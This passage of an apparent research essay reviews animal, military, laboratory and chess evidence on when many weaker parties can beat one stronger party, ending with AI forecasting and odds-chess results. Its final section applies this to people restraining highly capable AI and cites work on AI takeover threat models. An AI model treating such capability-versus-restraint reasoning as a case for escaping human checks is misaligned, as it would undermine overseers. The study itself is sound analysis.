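These results are weak evidence that a group of small fish gains very little from its numbers. The fish in a shoal were probably not acting as a coalition, and nothing required more than one of them to confront the intruder. Body mass was also a poor measure of strength, since it did not significantly predict which species won one-to-one encounters. One small but very aggressive species, the dusky farmerfish, accounted for 8 of the 11 encounters that body mass predicted correctly and the linear law did not. Without that species, the linear law did better than body mass alone.

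Numbers do not always decide contests between groups of the same species either. Green, Thompson and Cant (2022), in *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success*, analysed 19 years of fights between groups of banded mongooses. The number of males and the age of the oldest male most strongly affected which group won. Age may matter because old males have more experience of fighting. Among sifakas, a kind of lemur, relative group size had no effect on the outcome of 624 encounters. *The role of the residence-effect on the outcome of intergroup encounters* attributes the outcomes to location instead.

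### Chimpanzees deciding whether to fight

Because researchers cannot stage battles between chimpanzees, they play a recording of a strange male's call from a hidden loudspeaker and watch how the residents respond. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reviews one set of these experiments, in which only parties with at least three adult males approached the call.

*Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle* (Wilson, Britton and Franks, 2002) showed that a model based on the square law could predict which parties were willing to approach. For contests with several chimpanzees on each side, the model predicts that a party should fight only if it outnumbers its opponents by at least 1.5 to 1. If equally strong individuals fought at that ratio until the smaller party was wiped out, each member of the larger party would have a 25% chance of dying under the square law and 67% under the linear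 law.

The experiments measured willingness to fight, not the outcome of fights. Chimpanzees might avoid an even contest because they would probably lose, or because winning would not be worth the injuries. Larger parties should be bolder under either law, so the data support the square law only as far as they fit its particular curve. The figure of 1.5 is the model's prediction and assumes that all the chimpanzees are equally strong, so it cannot show how many ordinary males would confront an exceptionally strong one.

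Johnson and MacKay report that when a raiding party catches a lone chimpanzee, one attacker often holds him down while the others bite and hit him. The victim then cannot use most of his strength, so the attackers' risk may be even lower than the square law implies.

### Battles between armies

The best-known early success for Lanchester's equations was Engel's 1954 study of the American invasion of Iwo Jima in 1945, which found a reasonable match between predicted and actual American casualties. This was encouraging but not a demanding test, because it covered only one side's losses in one campaign, and a modeller can choose the killing rates that fit best.

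Studies of many battles have given much less support to the square law. If both sides lose only a small part of their force, the general model implies that

n's casualties / m's casualties ≈ constant × (m₀/n₀)^(θ − 1)

A graph of the logarithm of the casualty ratio against the logarithm of the force ratio should then be a straight line with a slope of θ − 1, which is 1 under the square law and 0 under the linear law.

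An analyst named Willard tried this calculation with battles fought between 1618 and 1905. His slopes ranged from −0.27 to −0.87, or θ between 0.13 and 0.73. Janice Fain repeated the calculation in 1977 for 60 engagements in Italy during the Second World War. The Dupuy Institute's *Category Lanchester Equations* reprints her article. Her first estimate of the slope was −0.594, or θ of about 0.41, and a more accurate approximation raised θ only to 0.59.

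Taken literally, a θ of 0.41 means that a force twice as large as an equally good opponent loses about 1.5 times as many people. The extra soldiers probably do not cause this directly. Commanders tend to send more troops against stronger positions, where they expect heavier losses, so comparing raw numbers probably underestimates the benefit of a larger force. The points on Fain's graph were also so scattered that no straight line fitted them well.

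Fain then replaced the number of troops with a score for combat power, which accounted for weapons, terrain, defensive positions and sometimes morale and leadership. The slope changed from −0.594 to +0.466, about halfway between the linear and square laws. Fain acknowledged that this somewhat distorted Lanchester's concept, and the scores relied a good deal on the analysts' judgment. An estimated exponent can therefore depend strongly on how strength is measured.

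Later work on larger battles has not supported the square law. The Dupuy Institute reports that Lanchester's equations failed when tested on detailed records of the Ardennes and Kursk campaigns. Johnson and MacKay conclude that the outcomes of land, air and combined battles are usually closer to the linear law. The equations may do better for short periods of continuous fighting. In one Korean War study that Fain cites, simulated units followed the tactics of the real ones, and the predicted casualties were within 1% to 13% of the actual figures.

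### Why armies gain less from numbers

Johnson and MacKay's main reason is that the weaker side can usually reduce its disadvantage. At Thermopylae in 480 BC, a few hundred Spartans and their allies held a narrow pass for three days against tens of thousands of Persians. The Persians could bring only a few men into action at a time until a Greek showed them a path around the pass. Modern soldiers can disperse, hide or take cover, which makes them harder for a larger enemy to aim at.

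Adding soldiers to a force can also give the enemy more targets. Johnson and MacKay cite a study of troops in training which found that, with automatic weapons, a force could take hits in proportion to its own numbers rather than the enemy's. If this happened to both sides, each would lose a fixed fraction of its members per minute regardless of the other's size, and θ would be zero. Some fighting of this kind could help explain estimates of θ below 1.

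Johnson and MacKay expect these tactics to be less useful to smaller groups, and a lone individual has nobody to guard his back or create a diversion. The exponents from battles may therefore be too low for fights between a coalition and one opponent. A lone fighter can still use a doorway or shoot from cover, though, and he needs less cover than an army does.

### Do people judge strength by the square of numbers?

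Johnson and MacKay propose that human psychology has adapted to the square law. They argue that most deadly fights in human evolution were raids by many people on a few, so natural selection should have favoured people who judged a group's strength by the square of its size. Three men facing one would then feel nine times as strong as their opponent. In modern battles, where the square law rarely holds, the same instinct would make the larger side overconfident.

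Their evidence for this is indirect. Psychologists have found that people, especially men, overestimate their own abilities, that they do so more in groups, and that overconfidence makes people more likely to fight. Humans also have a smaller size difference between the sexes than many other primates, which fits the idea that numbers have long mattered more than individual strength. But these findings would fit equally well if people judged strength by a lower power of group size, and confidence in a crowd may have other causes. Johnson and MacKay suggest a more direct test, in which people rate the strength of groups of different sizes and researchers find the exponent that best fits the ratings.

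Several experiments show that people take allies into account, although none estimates that exponent. *The Psychologist* describes one by Daniel Fessler and Colin Holbrook, published as *Friends Shrink Foes*. They showed 149 men on the streets of Santa Monica a picture of an armed man whose body was mostly hidden. Men who were out with friends tended to judge him smaller than men who were alone did.

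*Evolved Adaptations to War in Humans* (Bartusevičius, Aminihajibashi and colleagues, 2026) reports seven studies with about 12,000 participants in the United States. The last of these is the experiment closest to the proposed test. People rated the fighting capacity of groups of 4 to 10 figures on a scale from 1 to 10. Each additional member raised the rating by about 0.6 points. Including one larger figure also raised it slightly, but this effect faded as the group grew.

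Someone who judged by the square law would consider ten people 6.25 times as strong as four, compared with 2.5 times under the linear law. The ratings can't show which law people used, because a score of 8 does not necessarily mean twice the strength of a score of 4. One result fits another prediction by Johnson and MacKay, who expected men, but not necessarily women, to judge by the square law. Women gave higher ratings overall, but the difference shrank as groups grew, so men's ratings rose faster with group size. This could also have happened because women's ratings were already closer to the top of the scale.

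Another experiment is harder to reconcile with either law. Lourenco, Bonny and Schwartz (2016), in *Children and Adults Use Physical Size and Numerical Alliances in Third-Party Judgments*, showed preschool children and adults two groups of cartoon characters competing for a prize such as a birthday cake. In some trials, one group had twice as many members, but each member of the other group was four times as large. If strength is proportional to size, the larger characters should win under the linear law, and the two groups should be evenly matched under the square law.

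Both three-year-olds and adults favoured the larger characters when two of them faced four smaller ones, but favoured the smaller characters when 15 larger ones faced 30. Under either law, the answer should stay the same when the ratios do. The change is also the opposite of what Johnson and MacKay argue about real fights, where numbers should matter most when the groups are small. People may pay less attention to individuals when they see a crowd.

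### What the exponents imply for a coalition of 25

The table converts these estimates into the largest strength ratio that a coalition of 25 could check. The third column assumes an individual's ability only helps him harm others (λ = 1), and the last assumes it also protects him equally well (λ = 2).

| Source of the estimate | θ | Threshold if λ = 1 | Threshold if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square law, for comparison | 2 | 625 | 25 |
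| Termite battles | Between 1 and 2 | 25–625 | 5–25 |
| Linear law, closest to fire ants and most later battles | About 1 | About 25 | About 5 |
| Fain's engagements, raw numbers | 0.41–0.59 | 3.7–6.6 | 1.9–2.6 |
| Willard's battles | 0.13–0.73 | 1.5–10 | 1.2–3.2 |

The lowest figures are the least credible, because they come from battles in which commanders chose how many troops to send. A θ between 1 and 2 seems more reasonable for a coalition that can surround its target. Even then, the threshold could be anywhere from 5 to 625. Much of that uncertainty comes from λ, which none of these studies estimated.

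Applying any of these figures to a coalition of 25 against one individual many times as strong as each member also requires a long extrapolation. The termites fought at odds of no more than four to one, and most of Fain's engagements had force ratios between 1.5 and 4. The opponents in these fights were groups, usually made up of fighters similar to those on the other side.

Few studies have examined a single, much stronger opponent. Apart from the reef fish, the best example is a field observation in *Multi-Phase Defense by the Big-Headed Ant, Pheidole obtusospinosa, Against Raiding Army Ants*. Groups of four to six army ants attacked the much larger defenders one at a time, and most of the defenders' attempts to fight back failed. A 2026 study, *Differential Responses of the Ant Odontoponera transversa to Termite Chemical Signals*, placed a single predatory ant in a dish with one, three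 or five termite soldiers, but its purpose was to compare the defences of different termite species.

A similar experiment could estimate the threshold directly. Researchers would set single ants of known fighting ability against different numbers of smaller ones and find how many it took to beat each ant half the time. A graph of the logarithm of the ant's relative strength against the logarithm of that number would have slope θ/λ. The small ants would have to be willing to fight. When Lymbery and colleagues put a group of Argentine ants in with a single meat ant, the Argentine ants did not attack it.

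## Laboratory games in which people form coalitions

In laboratory games, the experimenter assigns strength to players at random, which field workers cannot do with monkeys. Random assignment separates the effect of strength on who allies with whom from the effects of age, kinship and temperament. The experimenter also decides how strengths combine, so these games can show which coalitions people form, but not which would win a real fight.

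### Three players and a board game

The psychologists W. Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff tested Caplow's predictions in *An experimental study of coalitions in the triad* (1957). Preston (1964) describes their design in *Temporary Coalitions in the Process of Coalition Formation*. Thirty groups of three men raced counters along a path of 67 spaces for a prize of 100 points. Each player drew a weight, and after every throw of a die all three moved at once by the number on the die times their weight. On a throw of 3, players with weights of 4, 3 and 2 moved 12, 9 and 6 spaces.

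The player with the greatest weight was therefore certain to win unless the other two allied. Allies exchanged their counters for one with their combined weight. They had to agree on how to divide the points and could not break the alliance during that game. Each group played three games with each of six sets of weights. The players rarely needed to throw the die because the weights already determined the winner.

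| Weights | Could the two weakest beat the strongest? | What the players did |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | Any two could beat the third | No clear preference among pairs |
| 3, 2, 2 | Yes, 4 to 3 | The two weaker players allied most often |
| 4, 3, 2 | Yes, 5 to 4 | The two weaker players allied most often |
| 2, 2, 1 | Yes, 3 to 2 | The two equally strong players allied least often |
| 3, 1, 1 | No, 2 to 3 | Fewer coalitions of any kind |
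| 4, 2, 1 | No, 3 to 4 | Fewer coalitions of any kind |

The strongest player was 1.5 times as strong as each of the others when the weights were 3, 2 and 2, and three times as strong when they were 3, 1 and 1. As expected, the men formed more coalitions when this ratio was below Caplow's threshold of 2 than when it was above it.

Younger players were less careful about whether a coalition could win. Vinacke and Gullickson (1963), in *Age- and Sex-Differences in the Formation of Coalitions*, repeated the game with children aged 7 and 8 and with teenagers. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, the two weak players often allied and lost in groups of boys of both ages and in groups of teenage girls. These players may have misunderstood the weights or wanted to show solidarity against the strongest player. There were only ten groups of each age and sex.

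When Vinacke and Arkoff gave three players weights of 4, 3 and 2, any two could beat the third. The two weaker players allied 59 times, the strongest and weakest 20 times, and the two strongest 9 times, according to the counts in Cole (1970), *Uelative Conflict*. The strongest player was therefore left with nothing in two thirds of these games, a result psychologists call "strength is weakness".

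### Did the players misread their weights?

The psychologists Kelley and Arrowood, who repeated the experiment in 1960, thought this result came from a misunderstanding. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, each player needs one partner and can win with either of the others, so nobody has a better bargaining position. They suspected that Vinacke and Arkoff had obscured this by mixing in games where the strongest player could beat the other two together. When they had people play 20 games with only these weights, the results moved closer to what game theory predicts for three equally powerful players.

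Another peculiarity of the board game is that the strongest player wins if nobody forms an alliance. This could mislead him into being slower than the others to look for a partner.

*Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation* (Wissink, van Beest and colleagues, 2021) used a game that removes this advantage. Three landowners have 4, 3 and 2 acres, and a developer will pay €100,000 for 5 or more acres, so nobody can sell alone. All three make their first offers at the same time, then see the offers and choose one. The game ends if two choose the same offer. Otherwise, they try again. Each group played only once, and players received real money in proportion to what they earned in the game.

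The two smaller landowners allied in 35 of 52 groups of Dutch students (67%) and in 52 of 80 groups recruited online (65%). Vinacke and Arkoff found almost the same rate, 67%. The result also held among players who had passed a quiz on the rules, so confusion about who could win is unlikely to be the main explanation. Practice can still weaken the effect, however. Wissink and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people's coalitions changed substantially over 10 to 70 games.

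Among the students, the strongest landowner received only 18% of all the money, while the middle one received 40% and the weakest 42%, as calculated from the counts and the average divisions. The online figures were within about one percentage point of these.

### The price of a strong partner

Wissink and colleagues attribute the effect to a norm that people should receive shares in proportion to their contributions. Under this norm, the weakest landowner would get 33% of the money by joining the strongest and 40% by joining the middle one. The middle landowner would get 43% by joining the strongest and 60% by joining the weakest. The two weaker landowners should therefore choose each other.

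Their first offers fit this explanation. In the student groups, the strongest asked for an average of 60% of the money, the middle one for 57% and the weakest for 42%. The two weaker landowners also avoided the strongest before seeing any offers, making 111 of their 122 first offers to each other.

Strong players were left out less often when they asked for less. Across the two experiments, the strongest landowner joined the winning pair in 20 of the 32 groups where he asked for less than the middle landowner, 8 of the 28 where he asked for the same amount, and 17 of the 72 where he asked for more. Players chose their own demands, so this comparison does not prove that lower demands caused the difference. Tilburg University, where Wissink did this work, reports that greed explains the high demands better than a sense of fairness does, and that strong players are also left out when they have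 earned their strength.

Cole tested the effect of the division of winnings more directly by fixing it in the rules. Groups of three fought a "truel", a three-way duel, with strengths such as 7, 6 and 5. Allies had to divide their winnings in proportion to their strengths in one version and equally in another. The table compares all these results.

| Experiment | Two strongest | Strongest and weakest | Two weaker | Share that left out the strongest |
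|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinacke and Arkoff | 9 | 20 | 59 | 67% |
| Wissink and colleagues, students | 2 | 15 | 35 | 67% |
| Wissink and colleagues, online | 6 | 22 | 52 | 65% |
| Cole, proportional division | 3 | 3 | 147 | 96% |
| Cole, equal division | 42 | 28 | 75 | 52% |

The difference between Cole's two versions supports the main idea of Ihara's third model, in which the weak unite because a strong ally takes more of the prize. When Cole removed that reason, the strongest player was left out much less often, though still more often than the one time in three expected by chance. Cole suggested that players may have paired neighbouring numbers, such as 7 with 6 or 6 with 5, and the strongest and weakest players did ally least often.

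When people bargain freely, the proportional norm seems to be weaker than in Cole's first version. In Wissink and colleagues' study, students who formed pairs gave the weaker partner 43% to 46% of the money, more than a proportional division would. Vinacke and Gullickson report that when the players had weights of 4, 3 and 2, six of 30 groups of male students and 18 of 30 groups of female students divided the points equally in every coalition they formed. The women still preferred coalitions of the two weaker players, so a more equal division was not enough to bring the strongest player into the coalition.

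### When partners can leave

In all these games, a coalition lasted until the partners had shared the prize. Preston changed this rule by letting players leave a coalition before the race ended. A player who then finished first alone kept the whole prize. Forty groups of three each played 30 board games with weights of 4, 3 and 2.

Under this rule, players at first mostly chose the stronger of their two possible partners. A strong partner moves the pair ahead faster, which appeals to a player who hopes to break away later. This choice was usually a mistake, because players who allied with the weaker opponent scored more. Groups that Preston had encouraged to compete kept choosing the stronger partner through all 30 games, while those encouraged to cooperate gradually shifted towards weaker partners. Partners stayed together in most games, but the possibility of leaving was enough to remove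 the usual preference for weak allies.

Cole found that players tended to fight on alone when a partner was free to break the agreement, and some avoided alliances altogether. This suggests that some of the early evidence for coalitions of the weak depended on the experimenter's guarantee that allies would keep their word.

Scoring can also change whom players oppose. Preston describes a later experiment by Vinacke in which points accumulated from game to game. The two players who were behind tended to ally against the leader, whatever weights they had drawn. People may therefore respond more to someone's accumulated success than to his strength in the current game.

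### One large player and three small ones

Apex games allow a test with a larger coalition, because the small players can win only if they all unite, while the large player needs just one ally. In *Too Big to Prevail* (Ke, Morath and colleagues, 2021), 240 participants in Wuhan played in groups of four, with new groups and roles in each of 15 rounds. Three players had 4 votes each, and the fourth had either 7 or 9. A coalition needed more than half of all the votes to win a prize. Whether the large player had 7 or 9 votes, it could win with any one ally, and the three small players could win together.

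In the first version, players proposed a coalition and a division of the prize at the same time, and the agreement was binding. The large player's Shapley value is half of the prize and each small player's is a sixth, whether the large player has 7 votes or 9. The results roughly matched these values. The large player was more likely than a small one to be in the winning coalition, so the three small players must have united in fewer than 40% of the games that produced a winner. Having 9 votes instead of 7 made no significant difference to the large player's chance of being in the winning coalition.

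In the second version, players first formed a coalition and only then voted on the division, which required more than two thirds of the coalition's votes. A large player with 7 votes has 64% of the votes in a coalition with one small player, so he needs his partner's consent. With 9 votes he has 69% and can take everything. The three small players are safer together, because any two of them have exactly two thirds of their coalition's votes and so cannot exclude the third.

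The small players seem to have understood this. The large player with 7 votes did about as well as under binding agreements, but the one with 9 votes joined winning coalitions significantly less often and earned less. This behavior resembles that in the model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, where people refuse to help someone who could remove them afterwards. But Ke and colleagues chose the two-thirds rule to make the two extra votes matter, so the result does not show that people generally start to avoid a partner who is about twice as strong as they are.

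In a third version, players could say before the coalition formed how they intended to divide the prize. This did not solve the problem of the large player with 9 votes, who could still promise to share and then take everything. Ke and colleagues had calculated that such promises would help him only if enough people strongly disliked breaking their word. With communication, groups did need slightly fewer proposals to reach an agreement.

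### Leaving the effort to an ally

Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Endogenous group formation in experimental contests*, studied a contest in which winning takes effort, unlike in these bargaining games. Three players, A, B and C, competed for 450 tokens, worth €10. Each chose how many tokens to spend on effort, and a side's chance of winning was its share of the total effort. Before some of the contests, A and B could vote on whether to fight C together and share the prize equally if they won. If they disagreed, the computer decided at random.

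When all three fight alone, each should spend 100 tokens and win a third of the time, for an expected profit of 50. If two ally against C, each ally has only 225 tokens at stake and can rely on the other to spend. By the earlier rule for constant costs, the allies should together spend half as much as C, with each ally spending 25 tokens and C spending 100. The alliance would then win a third of the time, and each ally would again make an expected profit of 50. C's expected profit would rise from 50 to 200, so the alliance would benefit only its opponent, which is another form of the paradox of alliance formation.

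People often chose to ally anyway. In the last ten rounds, A and B voted for an alliance 63% of the time when fighting alone carried a small fee of 5 tokens, and 49% of the time when the alliance carried the fee. Alliances also won much more often than the theory predicts, taking 48% of contests when the players chose them and 47% when the computer imposed them. All players spent more than predicted, but the allies must have come close to matching C's effort to win this often.

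Allies free-rode less and spent more when they had chosen to fight together. However, their opponent, C, also spent more against them, so their chance of winning hardly rose, and their average profit was lower (40 tokens compared with 47).

The players who fought hardest were the least willing to join an alliance. Someone who spent 50 tokens more than average when fighting alone had roughly 30% lower odds of voting for one. When the computer forced such players into an alliance, they spent more and their partners spent less. In the published version of the study, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) conclude that weakly motivated players have a reason to join and let others do the work, which gives strongly motivated players a reason to stay out. A voluntary coalition may therefore lack the members who would contribute most. But C was no stronger than A or B in this experiment, and people might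 be more willing to accept a partner who contributes little if they had little chance alone.

### What these games leave untested

A landowner could win at most €10, and a player left out of the deal lost nothing, so the cost-to-benefit ratio k was zero in the landowner game, as it was in the board games and apex games. In Ihara's models, the cost of losing drives the weakest individual to side with the strongest. The experiments leave out this cost, so they probably make coalitions of the weak look easier to form than they would be against a dangerous opponent.

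The rules also protect weaker players. The strong player cannot attack first, punish someone for making an offer to a rival or bribe a member with wealth from outside the game. According to Humphreys, the predictions of coalition models depend heavily on the order of bargaining and on which promises outsiders will enforce. Preston and Ke and colleagues found that changing just one such rule also changed which partners players preferred.

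Using students may matter less for the basic result, because the players Wissink and colleagues recruited online, whose average age was 37, behaved much like the students. However, nearly all the newer experiments matched people at random and gave them no chance to build a reputation, whereas Boehm's foragers lived together and could remember who had stood up to a bully.

None of these games required more than three people to unite. In a group of three, everyone can see who has refused to help. In a coalition of 25, each member would have more chances to leave the work to others and more reason to doubt that the others would all turn up.

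## Many weaker players against one stronger in games of skill

The rules of Vinacke and Arkoff's board game added partners' weights together, so partners with weights of 3 and 2 moved like one player with a weight of 5. Chess has no rule that combines players' strength. Thousands of people playing one game together against a champion still have one set of pieces and one move per turn, so their numbers help only if they choose better moves together than they would alone.

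### Chess ratings as a contest success function

A chess rating summarizes a player's past results. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half, a player's expected score in a game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. This is the ratio form of the contest success function, with each player's strength equal to 10^(rating/400). The strength ratio between two players is therefore

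R = 10^(D/400)

A gap of 400 rating points makes R equal to 10, so the stronger player can expect ten points for every point the weaker one scores, or 91% of the total. A gap of 200 rating points gives an R of about 3.2 and an expected score of 76%.

If skill simply added, n equal players would have n times the strength of one, and their joint rating would be higher than each player's own by

400 × log₁₀(n)

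If combined strength grew in proportion to the number of players, a hundred club players rated 1500 would together play at 2300, the level of a master. If it grew with the square of their number, they would play at 3100, better than any human. If it grew only with the square root, they would play at 1900.

A world champion rated 2800 is about 1,800 times as strong as a player rated 1500, so if strengths add, about 1,800 such players could hold the champion to an even score. This ratio describes only results, not how much more the champion knows about chess.

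### The World against a champion

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, began an online game against anyone who wanted to vote. Microsoft (1999), which hosted the game, counted more than 58,000 voters. Kasparov moved every 48 hours, and the voters had 24 hours to choose each reply by plurality. Four teenage experts suggested moves to them. Kasparov won after 62 moves, when 51% of voters chose to resign.

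The World did better against Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked player, in 2025. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the game was drawn after 32 moves and that five coaches advised the voters. The pieces on the back row started in random order, so memorized openings helped little. Each side had 24 hours per move, according to LatestLY's *Chess Grandmaster Magnus Carlsen Is Forced Into a Draw*, and Chess.com, the host, had predicted that Carlsen would win easily. Carlsen said that after the opening the World "didn't give me a single chance".

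Only a fraction of these people voted on any one move. The World cast 508,000 votes against Carlsen in 2025, or about 16,000 per move. Wikipedia's *Kasparov versus The World* reports more than 5,000 per move in 1999. If the average voter was rated 1500 and the voters' skill added up, the 1999 crowd would have played at about 2980 and the 2025 crowd at about 3180. Their expected scores against a champion rated 2800 would have been 74% and 90%, respectively.

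Crowds have done much worse than that. Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* mentions two other games, in which Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 players in 2024 and Carlsen beat a team of Norwegians in 2014. In these four games against current or former world champions, the crowds scored half a point out of four. A score of 12.5% corresponds to a rating gap of about 340 points, which would put the crowds at roughly 2460. This estimate is very rough, since one more draw would have reduced the gap to about 190 points. The comparison also depends on the voters' ratings. If they averaged only 1000, addition would predict about 2680 for the 2025 crowd, and a draw with Carlsen would be no worse than predicted.

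Expert advice makes the crowds' own contribution even harder to measure. The coaches in both 1999 and 2025 included a grandmaster, a title that generally requires a rating of 2500. If players' strengths could be added together, one player rated 2500 would count for as much as 316 players rated 1500. Voters who followed the best coach could have played at about 2500 without contributing anything themselves.

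In 1999 the voters did contribute, largely because one coach could recognize their good ideas and persuade others to vote for them. Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World* describes how Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion, collected the best analysis from the game's forum and built up a network of strong players. Richard Bean, writing about the game for the website Slashdot, judged that Krush put in far more effort than the other three coaches. Much of the forum was useless for finding analysis because people spent more energy on insults.

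Computers may also have helped the voters. Chess programs for home computers were weaker than Kasparov in 1999, but by 2025 anyone could run a free one that would beat Carlsen. Organizers cannot easily stop voters from consulting an engine at home, and a few who did so could have influenced thousands of others through the forum. The 24-hour time limit made this easier. It also let the voters divide up the analysis, while Carlsen had to do all of his alone in the same time.

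### When a vote improves on its voters

Suppose each player has a 60% chance of choosing a good move over a bad one. If 101 players choose independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, because most of them are unlikely to make a mistake on the same move. The French mathematician Condorcet described this effect in 1785.

But if the position contains a trap that gives each player only a 40% chance of choosing correctly, the majority of 101 will be right about 2% of the time. Adding voters then makes the mistake more likely. A crowd of equal players therefore does better than its members on problems that most of them can solve and worse on problems that most of them get wrong, and a champion wins largely by setting problems that most weaker players get wrong.

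The World almost made such a mistake on its fifth move against Carlsen. About 35% of voters chose a move that would have lost a piece, and that move came within 700 votes of being played. If about 350 people had switched to it from the leading move, the World would probably have lost the game. If voters chose independently, chance would rarely shift such a margin by more than about 200 votes at the average turnout, but one persuasive forum post could have shifted it much further.

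An error does little harm in a vote if few voters make it. On move 12 in 1999, about 2.4% of voters chose illegal moves that left their king in check, too few to change the outcome. But a brilliant move that only one voter in fifty can find will also lose the vote unless those who find it can explain it to the rest.

### Forecasting by groups and by AI

Chess players can see the whole board, but forecasters have to estimate the chances of events from incomplete information. They can pool their estimates by averaging them. If the members' errors are equally large and each pair has a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is smaller than a single member's by a factor of

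R* = 1 / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Here strength means accuracy, so someone who makes errors half as large is twice as strong. The formula gives the highest individual accuracy that a group can match by averaging.

| Correlation between errors | 10 members | 100 members | 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

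If forecasters' errors are independent, an individual must be √n times as accurate as each of the n group members to match the group's average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the individual never needs to be more than twice as accurate, however many people join the group. Forecasters who read the same news and make the same assumptions will share errors that averaging cannot remove, so a few members with different information may help the group more than thousands of similar ones.

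Good forecasters working as a group are still about level with the best AI systems. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots, usually by taking the median of each team's forecasts. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on December 1, Wilson (2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance.

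In spring 2026, the team of professionals beat the best single bot by about 4.5 points per question. Nine of the ten also beat every bot individually, so these results do not show weak forecasters restraining a stronger one. By summer, six of the ten were each less accurate than at least one bot, and a future team may therefore provide a better test.

The bots' results show that adding weak members can hurt a team. In spring, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, and larger teams did worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, while a team of the top ten trailed by 0.26. A median weights every member equally, so a majority of poor forecasters can outweigh the good ones. One bot-maker instead combined several AI models and included one partly because its forecasts correlated weakly with the others'.

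AI systems have also caught up with top human forecasters in other comparisons. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically level with the median of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records.

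Good Judgment, the firm that employs many superforecasters, disputes this. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the forecasters worked largely alone, although teams that discuss and update their forecasts do better. The firm has a commercial interest in the question, but its objection matters here because ForecastBench tested averaging without discussion, and discussion is what let good ideas spread in the 1999 chess game.

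Prediction markets also pool judgments, and they let more confident people bet more. ForecastBench gives its entrants the current market price for some questions. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that, by August 2026, none of 527 forecasters had reliably beaten that price and 442 had done worse. The superforecaster median did not reliably beat it either. A market price may therefore still be at least as accurate as the best AI systems, though some of the traders who set it may now be using AI.

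### Extra pieces against an engine

No human can compete with a top chess engine on equal terms, so organizers give the human "odds" by removing some of the engine's pieces. If players with a certain rating then score 50%, the missing pieces offset the gap in skill between those players and the engine. Unlike a crowd, the human still thinks alone, so these matches measure how far extra resources can make up for weaker play.

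The most extensive results come from versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, that developers have adapted for games in which it starts with fewer pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games in November 2025 in which the engine started without a rook. Each human had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while the engine moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. The engine scored 22 points out of 31 against opponents with an average rating of 2166. This gives it a performance rating of 2321, which is 400 × log₁₀(22/9) ≈ 155 points above that average.

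The table compares this with other recent results. The time limits apply to the human players.

| Handicap | Time limit | Opponents | Engine's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds per move | Joel Benjamin, rated 2473 | 44% |
| Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Fabiano Caruana, world number two | 94% |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | Jerusalem players, average 2166 | 71% |
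| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | Top-50 grandmasters, average 2714 | 75% |
| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second | Jeffery Xiong, over 2700 in blitz | 41% |

The two knight-odds results date from January 2025 and come from a forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). The last row is the newest result and comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). In those games, the engine started without its queen and its opponents started without a knight. Several grandmasters tried to win a $300 prize for a positive score over 30 games, and only Xiong succeeded.

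Time to think makes a large difference. With rook odds, the engine performed at 2909 in blitz and 2321 in slow games. That gap of almost 600 points is a strength ratio of about 30, so slowing down helps a player as much as adding the skill of 29 equal partners. The figure is approximate because the groups of opponents were different. Still, it suggests that having 24 hours per move may have helped the World hold Carlsen to a draw at least as much as its number of players did.

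For slow games, the Jerusalem report estimates that a player needs a rating of about 2400 to score evenly against the engine with an extra rook, and about 2600 with an extra knight. Suppose the engine would play at 3500 without a handicap. Nobody can measure this rating directly because people almost never score against the engine on even terms. A knight would then be worth 900 points and a rook 1,100. If teammates' strengths add, a team would need about 180 equal players to gain as much as a knight provides, and about 560 to gain as much as a rook.

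A player with an extra piece still has to play accurately to win. Everyone who won at rook odds in Jerusalem had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by another engine, and some players with more than 90% lost. The winners exchanged pieces until the position was simple enough for their extra rook to decide the game, while the engine tried to avoid exchanges and keep the position complicated. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who writes about engines, explains that in odds games, creating and maintaining tension matters more than playing the best moves, even if this means giving up more material.

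Developers have also made the engine much better at exploiting human weaknesses. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that David Navara scored 70% with an extra knight in March 2024. The knight more than offset the gap in skill. That December, Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating, also had an extra knight but scored only 32% against a version trained specifically for odds games, so the knight was no longer nearly enough. Taken at face value, the difference between the two results is worth about 280 rating points, though the matches had only 10 and 14 games.

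## Estimating the threshold for people facing highly capable AI

Chess players can calculate a strength ratio from two ratings, but nobody has a comparable figure for a conflict between people and highly capable AI. A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no published estimate of how many times stronger than a person an AI could be before people could no longer check it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a gap between what AI systems can do and the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to restrain them. This gap does not provide a universal safety threshold, because safeguards may remain adequate as it widens or be inadequate even if it stays the same.

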